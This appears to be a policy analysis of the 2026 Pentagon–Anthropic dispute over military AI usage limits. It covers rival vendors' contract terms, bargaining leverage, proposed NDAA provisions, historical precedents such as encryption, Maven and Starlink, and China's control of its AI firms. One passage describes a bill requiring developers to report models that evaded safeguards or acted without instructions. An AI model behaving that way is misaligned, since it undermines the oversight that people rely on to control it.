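The appeals courts' rulings on the penalties will not bring back Anthropic's two bans. The Pentagon can set its own terms as long as capable developers accept them, so a developer's refusal limits what the military can do only if the military has no adequate substitute. By May 2026, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

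### When a refusal binds the buyer

Suppose the best model is worth 100 points a year to a military that can use it for anything lawful. The numbers are invented, and only the comparisons matter. The developer forbids some uses, which lowers the model's value to the military by 10 points, to 90. The military can accept those restrictions or switch to the best model available without them. If it switches, it has to get new security approvals and rebuild software, but only once.

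| Best unrestricted substitute | Worth per year | Cost of switching | Worth in first year | Better choice in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Accept the terms |
| Weak model | 70 | 5 | 65 | Accept the terms |
| Close rival, hard to install | 96 | 15 | 81 | Accept the terms |
| Close rival, easy to install | 96 | 2 | 94 | Switch |

The military gains by switching if it values the forbidden uses more than the quality it gives up plus the one-time loss from switching. A large one-time loss protects the developer only for a while. If the military switches to the rival that is close in quality but hard to install, it loses 9 points in the first year and gains 6 in every later year, so it comes out ahead overall in the third year.

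Now suppose four developers have models worth 100, 96, 94 and 92, and switching is free. If the first three insist on the limits, the military takes the fourth model at 92, which is still better than the 90 it would get by accepting the limits. If all four insist, it might have to fall back on an open-weight model worth 75, so it does better to accept the limits. A developer that agrees to drop the limits while the others refuse gets all the business, so each company has a reason to agree before another does.

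Rivalry between states can help either side in this bargain. An official who worries about China will be more reluctant to accept a drop in quality, which helps the developer of the best model, but will probably also value the forbidden uses more. Rivalry has also removed some substitutes. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that last year's defense bill banned certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek, whose models anyone else can download.

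Claude had been the only model cleared for classified work, which gave Anthropic a strong position, but alternatives emerged quickly in 2026. By October, OpenAI had matched Anthropic on Epoch's index. Anthropic's remaining leverage was mostly the time and effort needed to replace Claude, and the Pentagon had already done that work over about six months.

Officials are also trying to make it easier to switch vendors again. When Google agreed to supply classified networks in April, Cameron Stanley, who oversees AI at the Pentagon, said it was important not to rely on one company, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump's June directive gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in leading models "from multiple vendors". Any large customer might do this to guard against outages and high prices, but it also removes most of what a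 single vendor could gain by refusing the government's terms.

The example leaves out precedent. A buyer that accepts one supplier's limits may expect other suppliers to ask for their own. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably give up more to remove Anthropic's bans than it would lose from the bans themselves.

### Limits that companies dropped without an order

The government had willing suppliers partly because developers had loosened their limits before any official threatened them. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

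In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors, although its policy still barred military use by everyone else. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued that democracies would benefit if American open models beat "models from China and elsewhere". A few days earlier, news reports had revealed that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model. Meta's policy forbade this, but the company could not prevent it because it had published the weights. The ban had therefore restrained the American military more than the Chinese military. This is the most convincing form of the Pentagon's argument about safety terms.

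Google followed in February 2025 by removing a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it.

Executives at two of the three companies cited foreign competition. They also had a commercial reason to do so, because citing China makes pursuing defense contracts sound like a duty. Each company could see its competitors entering the defense market, which would have been enough reason to enter it. Anthropic moved in the same direction by allowing government customers uses that its commercial policy prohibited, though it kept its two bans.

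### The agreements of 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon signed similar contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreeing to pay each up to $200 million (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The new negotiations were about classified networks and the "any lawful use" clause.

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic and published parts of the text. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the military needs strong models because of "potential adversaries who are increasingly integrating AI technologies into their systems". The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Two of these resemble Anthropic's.

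OpenAI relies on both its contract and the way it delivers its models to enforce its terms. It provides the models only through the cloud, with safety software that it runs itself, and its engineers with security clearances work with the Pentagon. It says it will not hand over models without safety training. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and told officials that they should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

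If this description is accurate, OpenAI kept more practical control than Anthropic had. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi writes that the government version of Claude had software that could refuse requests, but the district court found that its monitoring could only record risk scores. Michael feared that Anthropic would change Claude during an operation, but Anthropic could not do that. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, while the Pentagon is using the model. The Pentagon accepted that from OpenAI, so its quarrel with Anthropic was probably more about trust and authority than about technical control over the model.

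In late April, Google amended its $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which had used Google's Gemini models only on unclassified systems, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The amendment permits "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees had signed a letter against such a deal, The Next Web reports. A similar employee protest in 2018 made Google give up a military contract, but this time its leaders went ahead, Fortune (2026) reports.

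In February, after an internal ethics review, Google quietly withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build swarms of drones that obey spoken commands. The Pentagon did not punish it for leaving. A company needs no special contract term to stay out of a project, but Google cannot easily stop the Pentagon from using Gemini for similar work later.

xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Google did. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They agreed to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", Vincent reports. Several of these companies mainly provide chips or cloud computing, so the list overstates how many substitutes for Claude the Pentagon gained. It still included the two developers closest to Anthropic.

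### What the published wording forbids

| Developer | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control of technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Bans lethal autonomous warfare | Bans mass surveillance | Anthropic trains in refusals before delivery |
| OpenAI | Bans independent direction of weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | Bans intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | OpenAI runs and updates them |
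| Google | States that the model "should not be used for" them without "appropriate human oversight and control" | Covers mass surveillance in the same sentence | Google must help change them on request |
| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's clause on weapons may forbid very little. It applies only where existing rules require "human control", but the Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires only human judgment, which does not necessarily mean a person approves each attack.

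The policy can also change, and in June Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies that existed when it signed. But the published text gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing and not in the one about human control, so an update could change what the contract requires on human control.

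OpenAI's better argument is that it delivers its models only through the cloud. A drone that has to keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio needs a model on board, and OpenAI does not supply one. But a model in a data center could still choose targets and send them to drones with a working connection. OpenAI's classifiers might detect this if they can distinguish it from the planning work the contract allows.

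OpenAI's first surveillance terms with the Pentagon were weak. They prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and only as far as existing law did. On March 2, the company and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The ban addresses much of the gap in surveillance law that had worried Anthropic, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow an agency to collect information about Americans while watching someone else. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

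Michael signed his memorandum against Anthropic on the day OpenAI announced this addition. The Pentagon was therefore willing to limit domestic surveillance by contract, at least for a company that had already accepted "all lawful purposes" and described the limit as consistent with existing law. This makes it harder to argue that such a limit would by itself have endangered military operations.

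Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in that it expressly covers "target selection". But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording for a contractual ban. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to both halves of the sentence, in which case Google has accepted mass surveillance with proper human oversight. TechRadar quotes another clause that denies Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, so its limits look more like a statement of intentions than terms it could enforce.

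Many of the contract terms remain secret. OpenAI has published only extracts, and Google's terms became public through press reports. It is unclear from the published passages who decides whether a disputed use is lawful, or how a company would learn about a violation on a classified network. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but it would probably have to discover the breach first through its own classifiers and engineers. For most of the other companies, the public knows little more than the phrase "lawful operational use".

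### The clause in practice

Hegseth's January memorandum gave officials until early July to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The agreements signed before that deadline contain three or four versions of the phrase, and at least two also include statements about weapons and surveillance. In practice, the clause has been a starting point for negotiation. Developers can get some of their concerns into the contract if they accept that the law, as the government reads it, sets the outer limit.

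Civilian agencies may get stricter terms. In March the *Financial Times* reported that the General Services Administration had drafted terms under which AI companies would grant the government an irrevocable license to use their models for any lawful purpose. A developer that avoided the Pentagon altogether could still face the same demand. An irrevocable license could also take away a developer's simplest remedy, which is to stop supplying a customer that misuses the model. The draft matters for surveillance of Americans too, because civilian agencies include the FBI and hold the government's tax and benefit records.

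If every agency requires a standard clause, a developer that wants any federal business must accept it and can no longer compete for government customers by offering better safety terms. By August, technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House to keep receiving federal contracts, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

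### Proposals to put the limits in law

If Congress banned a military use of AI, the ban would apply to every model the military uses. The Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers, and no developer would lose business by respecting it. The ban would also narrow every existing "any lawful use" clause without renegotiation.

Congress is most likely to set rules through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the Pentagon and has passed every year since 1961. Last year's act mostly set reporting requirements. For example, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09 for an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon must also build a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, but the first assessments aren't due until January 2028, when developers will have replaced today's models several times.

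The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 is close to a vote. By October, the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On December 8, the House Armed Services Committee released a final text of 4,110 pages. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, but the Senate wanted to combine it with many other bills. The two chambers took different approaches in the AI provisions they wrote in the summer, and negotiators may have changed those provisions since.

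The House version gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and required procedures for identifying which commander authorizes, supervises and can stop each use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the policy would also cover AI that recommends targets or helps plan operations, which US forces used in the Iran war. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this broader coverage a "big change". Such systems leave the final decision to a person, so Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have applied to most of them. But a planner who approves hundreds of suggested targets may exercise little real judgment about any of them.

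The Senate committee put more of the rules into the bill itself. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Operators must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down.
- The system must record the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts.
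- The military may not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, amended a defense bill to keep people responsible for lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Republican majority accepted much of what Democrats proposed, so limits on military AI have some support in both parties.

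None of this would restore Anthropic's ban. The Senate committee endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its bill kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added detail about what that requires, but left open whether the Pentagon could still waive its reviews. Testing may also suffer, because the Pentagon has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

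The Senate committee's text on surveillance was less specific than rival bills from Democratic senators. Surveillance is where a statute could do the most good, because the law lets the government buy and analyze so much personal data. Yet OpenAI's contract sets a clearer limit on purchased data than the committee's general language does. A later administration or a different supplier could drop that limit without asking Congress.

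Outside groups wanted firmer rules. In June, ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked for members of the armed forces to have the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. In October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust limits in the NDAA. The main objection is that Congress is slow and may write rules that soon become obsolete. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to review them. Expiry would suit a ban adopted because models are unreliable, but it makes less sense for limits on surveillance, which become more necessary as models improve.

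A statute stops companies from competing by offering weaker safety terms, but fear of a rival can also sway legislators. Congress could repeal the statute if members came to believe that China was gaining an advantage by having no such rule.

### New duties for contractors

Some lawmakers cite the same rivalry in arguing for more oversight of developers. In October Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were working "to steal our most sensitive technology". Companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights and report a theft within 72 hours. They would also have to tell the Pentagon about models that had evaded safeguards or acted without instructions, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

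This bill addresses the Pentagon's stated worry about Anthropic more directly than the supply-chain designation did. It would give officials regular reports on how any developer's models misbehave, without requiring them to guess at a company's motives. The reports would depend on the developer's honesty, as the Pentagon's trust in any model already does.

Smaller contractors also face duties. Last year's NDAA required the Pentagon to write security requirements for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI, and to weigh the benefits of those requirements against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. One Senate bill, published on GovInfo, defines a covered AI contract to include fine-tuning, hosting and integration, so any duties attached to that definition could reach cloud providers and software firms as well as developers. The House has also tried to reduce contractors' obligations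 with a provision in its version of the NDAA that would limit the special clauses the Pentagon applies to commercial products, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed tying Pentagon contracts to a "functional bill of materials" for AI, roughly a list of the AI components in a product. Such a list would have helped contractors in March, when many had no record of where they had used Claude. It would help them find security flaws, and would also make it easier for the Pentagon to remove the next developer that refuses its terms.

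## What do earlier conflicts between states and technology firms show?

The US government fought American companies over important technologies long before it fought Anthropic, usually with a foreign rival in mind. Rivalry helped the government in some disputes and the companies in others, depending mostly on whether the government had another way to get what it wanted.

### Nuclear energy as a monopoly, then an industry

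Congress passed its first nuclear law in 1946, soon after the United States built the atomic bomb and as relations with the Soviet Union were turning into the Cold War. Congress wanted to keep the technology secret and produce more weapons. Companies had helped build the bomb, but as contractors on a government project, so they had little to bargain with.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new U.S. Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon. Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making this material or for weapons, and promised to compensate the owners. Companies could run the commission's plants under contract, with frequent inspections. Anyone who leaked nuclear secrets to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

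Eight years later, in 1954, Congress gave companies access to secret nuclear data and let them own reactors, though the government kept title to the fuel until 1964, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. The Soviet Union was again a large part of the reason. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) says officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that countries that needed electricity would "gravitate toward the U.S.S.R." if it won the nuclear power race. Companies also told Congress that they could make no progress without the secret data.

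The companies had leverage because most utilities were in no hurry to pay for nuclear power, which was certain to cost much more than power from fossil fuels. The Atomic Energy Commission offered to subsidize their research and lend them fuel without charge for seven years. Some Democrats in Congress backed a bill for the government to build six reactors itself. Their supporters argued that the country was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, but the bill narrowly failed.

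The hurry affected safety too. The commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Willard Libby, another commissioner, said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology before it could develop. The commission then approved an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, although its own safety advisers had reservations. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, but no one was injured. In 1974 Congress broke up the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The private nuclear industry still exists, and the government still has its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

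### How foreign competition helped free encryption

In the 1990s, US officials worried that encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, would hide criminals from the police and foreign targets from the National Security Agency (NSA). The United States had no rival like the Soviet Union at the time. The important competition was between companies, and many of the foreign ones were in friendly countries. Encryption is therefore a weaker example of great-power competition than nuclear energy, but it is the best example of how companies can use foreign competition against their own government.

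In 1993 the White House introduced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of each chip's key. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, police could get the key with a court order. Nearly all the public comments opposed the chip. The government adopted it as a standard anyway, but hardly anyone built products with it. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the police's access. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, call his discovery the final blow to the chip. Until about 1997, the administration kept trying to get companies to adopt other forms of key escrow.

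The US government restricted encryption mainly through export controls. No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption at home, but the government treated it as a munition, and in 1994 it rarely let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as many guesses as a 40-bit key. Many companies sold the weaker version everywhere because making two versions was expensive. In 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to allow 56-bit exports for two years to companies that promised to build products with recoverable keys.

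The companies answered that foreign customers would buy strong encryption from someone else. A software trade group had counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, compared with 133 American ones. If the companies were right, the controls reduced American companies' sales without keeping encryption from anyone who wanted it. Froomkin (1996), in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, similarly argued that the chip would hurt American sales if foreign competitors offered products without police access. By 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute was predicting losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years.

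Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the dispute over key escrow and concluded that the threat to foreign sales most likely ended the policy. The interviews took place more than 20 years later, and several interviewees had worked for the winning side. But former officials mostly agreed with the conclusion, including the co-chair of the White House's encryption committee. One NSA official disagreed and gave more weight to court rulings and public anger about privacy.

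The economic argument against key escrow may have been more effective politically than it was sound. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought companies might have been able to sell key escrow abroad by leaving each country's keys with its own authorities, but nobody trusted a spy agency's opinion about software markets.

Some officials also came to see a security advantage in exports. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Jarvis and Martin that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one that the US government knew nothing about.

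Meanwhile, companies and privacy groups lobbied Congress, where five committees worked on a bill to loosen the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The administration opposed the bill but announced in September 1999 that it would loosen the controls itself. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), officials said the new policy would let American companies compete with foreign ones. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, denied that the White House had given up security to please industry. He said the Pentagon had written the first draft because its own networks needed strong encryption. Hamre had an obvious reason to avoid calling the change a retreat, but the Pentagon did need the encryption it had been helping to restrict.

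From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers in most of the world, usually after a technical review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) kept some reporting rules and required licenses for many sales to foreign governments. That October, the bureau stopped treating government customers in the European Union and several other friendly countries differently from private ones.

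Strong encryption became common, but the government kept looking for ways around it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA program to break internet encryption and get weaknesses built into commercial products. Jarvis and Martin speculate that the agency may have put more money into secret access because it had lost the public argument. The FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple again showed the government's interest in getting around encryption.

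### Google leaves Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI, in a program called Project Maven. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon's innovation advisers had compared the race to adopt AI to the race for "nuclear weapons in the 1940s". Google's managers wanted the work because they hoped to sell more cloud services to the government.

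After Google's drone contract with the Pentagon became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018), and several resigned. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune, *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and later cited them as one reason for not bidding on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. But it did not rule out other military work on AI, The Intercept (2018) reported.

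The employees had leverage over Google because it did not want to lose skilled engineers, but they had very little over the Pentagon. Other technology giants had wanted the Maven contract, and Palantir took over much of the work. In 2026, the Pentagon removed Claude from Palantir's Maven Smart System, so the program has now continued without two companies that objected to some military uses of their AI.

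Officials brought up China most forcefully after Google had decided to leave. At a Senate hearing in March 2019, Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary, complained of Google's "support to China and their lack of support for the Department of Defense" (Doubleday, 2019, *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD*). CBS News' *Top US General* reports that General Joseph Dunford, the country's highest-ranking officer, said work by American companies in China was "more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military" than an indirect one. Senator Josh Hawley called Google "a supposedly American company". Google had considered launching a search engine in China, but by then it said it had "no plans" to do so, according to VOA.

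The comparison with China made an ethical refusal look like disloyalty. The officials were complaining about Google's wider work in China. Their criticism would have been fairer if Google had been doing for the Chinese military what it refused to do for the American one. They also did no more than criticize. The Pentagon already had the power under Section 3252 to exclude suppliers, which it later used against Anthropic, but it did not use that power on Google, and the two continued to do business.

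Google kept its pledge on weapons until February 2025. By the time it agreed to supply classified networks in 2026, its employees were in a weaker position. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that a new protest letter had about a thousand signatures. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had reduced workers' leverage and made organizing harder, and that Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists. A current researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract. Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms, which it could not do so easily in 2018.

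### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite network, owned by the American company SpaceX, that provides internet access almost anywhere. SpaceX began sending terminals to Ukraine after Russia invaded in February 2022. The US government wanted to help Ukraine resist Russia without entering the war itself, and Ukraine wanted to use Starlink for whatever would help it win, including controlling drones. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Ukraine's defenders had "no viable alternative" to Starlink. SpaceX could also restrict the service remotely while Ukrainian forces were using it.

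That month Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's military use of Starlink, and mentioned reports that Ukrainian forces were using it to control drones. According to SpaceNews, she accepted its use for military communications but not for "offensive purposes", which she said the ordinary customer agreement limited. She acknowledged that SpaceX had not thought much about how Ukraine might use the service.

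SpaceX's written terms were a poor guide to what it would allow. Fox Business' *SpaceX limits Ukraine's military use of Starlink satellite business* reports that user documents described Starlink as not designed for offensive or defensive military operations. Yet Shotwell did not object to soldiers using it to talk to each other during a battle, which is part of a military operation. Ukraine therefore depended on how SpaceX interpreted its own terms. The Pentagon later said it feared a similar dependence on Anthropic.

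The best-known and most disputed episode concerns SpaceX's control of Starlink coverage in Ukraine. In a September 2023 biography of SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink near Crimea in 2022 to stop a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an urgent request to switch it on because SpaceX would have been complicit in escalating the war. Isaacson then accepted that Musk had refused to extend coverage and had not cut it off. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage elsewhere in Ukraine during a counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

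Even on Musk's account of Crimea, a private citizen decided whether an ally of the United States could carry out an attack. He may have been right about the danger of escalation, but governments normally make such decisions, and Ukraine had no other supplier.

SpaceX had no military contract when Musk refused the request. In September, Fortune (2023) reported that the Pentagon had since signed one to pay for Starlink in Ukraine but was keeping the terms and cost secret. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said military planners had begun to reconsider what their agreements with suppliers needed to spell out, because a supplier might refuse a similar request in a future war. SpaceX was also developing Starshield, a separate network for government customers that Musk said the US government would own and control.

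The United States paid SpaceX for a more dependable service and did not threaten to seize the Starlink network or exclude the company. The Pentagon relied on SpaceX for much more than communications in Ukraine, and the company's leverage probably made paying the only sensible choice at the time. Three years later SpaceX was among the companies that agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

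### Which side gained from the rivalry?

Rivalry strengthened the U.S. government most in 1946, when it already owned nuclear technology and wanted to keep it from the Soviet Union. By 1954 the rival was the same, but the government wanted a civilian nuclear industry quickly and needed companies' money and staff to build one. Ukraine needed SpaceX even more urgently, and rivalry with Russia gave the U.S. government a reason to pay for the company's satellite service instead of punishing the company.

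Rivalry with China gave officials a way to criticize Google, but the availability of other contractors mattered more. Google did not need the Pentagon's money, so it could refuse the work, and the Pentagon could let it go because other companies could do the work instead.

The outcome also depended on what the company wanted. In the early 1950s and again in the 1990s, companies wanted the government to remove restrictions, and foreign competition was a good argument for removing them. A developer that wants to keep its safety terms is asking the government to accept restrictions, so the same argument works against it. SpaceX was still able to impose limits on Ukraine during wartime because the country had no alternative supplier. Four American cases cannot establish a general rule, but they give little reason to expect that foreign competition will help a company defend its safety terms when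 the government can buy from someone else.

### How much AI resembles the earlier cases

| Case | Who developed the technology | Could the government manage without the firm? | Could the firm stop a use already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, 1946 | The government and its contractors | Yes, for weapons | No |
| Encryption, 1990s | Government agencies, academics and companies | Yes, since it mainly wanted to restrict sales | No |
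| Project Maven, 2018 | Google, largely for commercial use | Yes, others wanted the work | Only by ending its own work |
| Starlink, 2022–2023 | SpaceX | Ukraine could not | Yes |
| Claude, 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, after about six months | No |

The nuclear monopoly is the least similar case to a government takeover of AI, though it is a popular model for one. In 1946 Congress mostly kept what the government had already built and paid for. A takeover of AI would mean taking models, computers and staff from companies whose investors had paid for them. Congress would also have to pass a law, as it did in 1946, since President Truman's attempt to seize the steel mills without one failed in court. Even if a government owned every official copy of a model, it could lose control of it, because anyone who obtains the model's weights can copy them in minutes, whereas bomb fuel was scarce and needed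 enormous plants to produce.

The situation in 1954 was more like the present one. Private companies could provide money that the government did not want to spend itself, and officials feared that too many rules would let a rival get ahead. The Atomic Energy Commission's experience shows the risk of leaving all safety decisions to the state, because an agency trying to win a race may relax its own precautions.

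Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, reached users around the world in the 1990s despite American export rules, and people now download open-weight AI models just as easily. A government that restricts its own companies' software therefore has to consider what foreigners can get elsewhere. That argument persuaded officials in the 1990s, and it would be even stronger in a dispute about AI exports because many of the alternatives are Chinese.

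The argument about foreign sales is much less useful to a developer defending its usage policy. Key escrow would have changed the products that American companies sold abroad, but an "any lawful use" clause affects only what the US government may do with its own copy. Anthropic's foreign customers would have received the same Claude whether or not it had signed such a clause. If a government ordered a developer to weaken the model it sold to everyone, or to give officials access to customers' data, the developer could use the argument again.

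Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the closest precedent for the 2026 dispute, in which another company also refused on ethical grounds. Neither refusal stopped the military from using AI, because other suppliers were willing to provide it. In 2019 officials accused Google of helping China's military but let it leave the project without a formal penalty. In 2026 they excluded an American company that had cut off Chinese-controlled customers. Both disputes took place during rivalry with China, so that rivalry alone cannot explain why the government treated the second company so much more harshly.

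Ukraine's reliance on Starlink comes closest to the situation that worries the Pentagon, in which a military depends on technology it did not invent and cannot quickly copy. But Ukraine depended on Starlink far more than the Pentagon depended on Claude. A competitor to Starlink would have needed years to launch enough satellites, while several developers had models not far behind Anthropic's. SpaceX could also change its service during a war, while Anthropic could not change a model it had delivered.

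If one developer were far ahead of the others and supplied its model only through servers it controlled, AI would be much more like Starlink. An "any lawful use" clause would then give the Pentagon permission to use the model but would not guarantee continued service. Kendall's idea of settling in advance what a supplier must provide in wartime would address that risk more directly and still let both sides agree on a few forbidden uses.

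## How do China and other states treat their AI developers?

The case for the "any lawful use" clause starts from the premise that no supplier's terms restrict China's armed forces, which seems to be right in practice. At least one leading Chinese developer forbade military use, but the army can ignore such terms, mainly because it can download the models. Its ability to ignore them is therefore weak evidence that the companies are eager to help.

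### Beijing's levers over companies

Foreign officials cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017 more often than any other Chinese law. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask companies for help. The authorities can detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing these agencies, or bring criminal charges against them.

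Lawyers disagree about how far this duty goes. In 2018, lawyers for the Chinese equipment maker Huawei argued that the law did not allow Beijing to order a company to build back doors into its products. The wording allows that reading, but a company that relied on it would have to persuade a court that answers to the Communist Party. In the United States, Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon before judges independent of it.

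The law is also limited to intelligence work, so it does not require a company to supply the army with a model. A separate 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has declared a defense mobilization. That power is closer to the expired Title II of the US Defense Production Act than to any power American officials have today.

In peacetime, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) mostly buys what it wants. Military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, is meant to make that easier by moving technology between civilian and military organizations and opening defense contracts to more companies. The PLA publishes detailed requests for AI, and *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that the PLA wants to attract commercial vendors outside the traditional defense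 industry. The PLA would have less need to publish such requests if it could simply order companies to help.

Beijing also has less visible ways to influence companies. State-backed funds have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, the creator of TikTok. The ByteDance stake came with a board seat. Chinese companies must also accommodate Communist Party organizations, and party rules call for a branch wherever three or more party members work. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A branch in a private company has much less formal power, but it gives officials a way to reach the managers.

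State money may matter more than any of this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report with the House committee on China, found that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. The Republican chairmen of both committees want tougher restrictions on Chinese AI, so they had reason to stress these ties. Still, a company that needs state money to train its next model will be reluctant to refuse the government's requests.

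### Refusals that the government writes

China regulates the output of the AI models its companies offer to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Before launching a service that could sway public opinion, a company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

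Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, companies had to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

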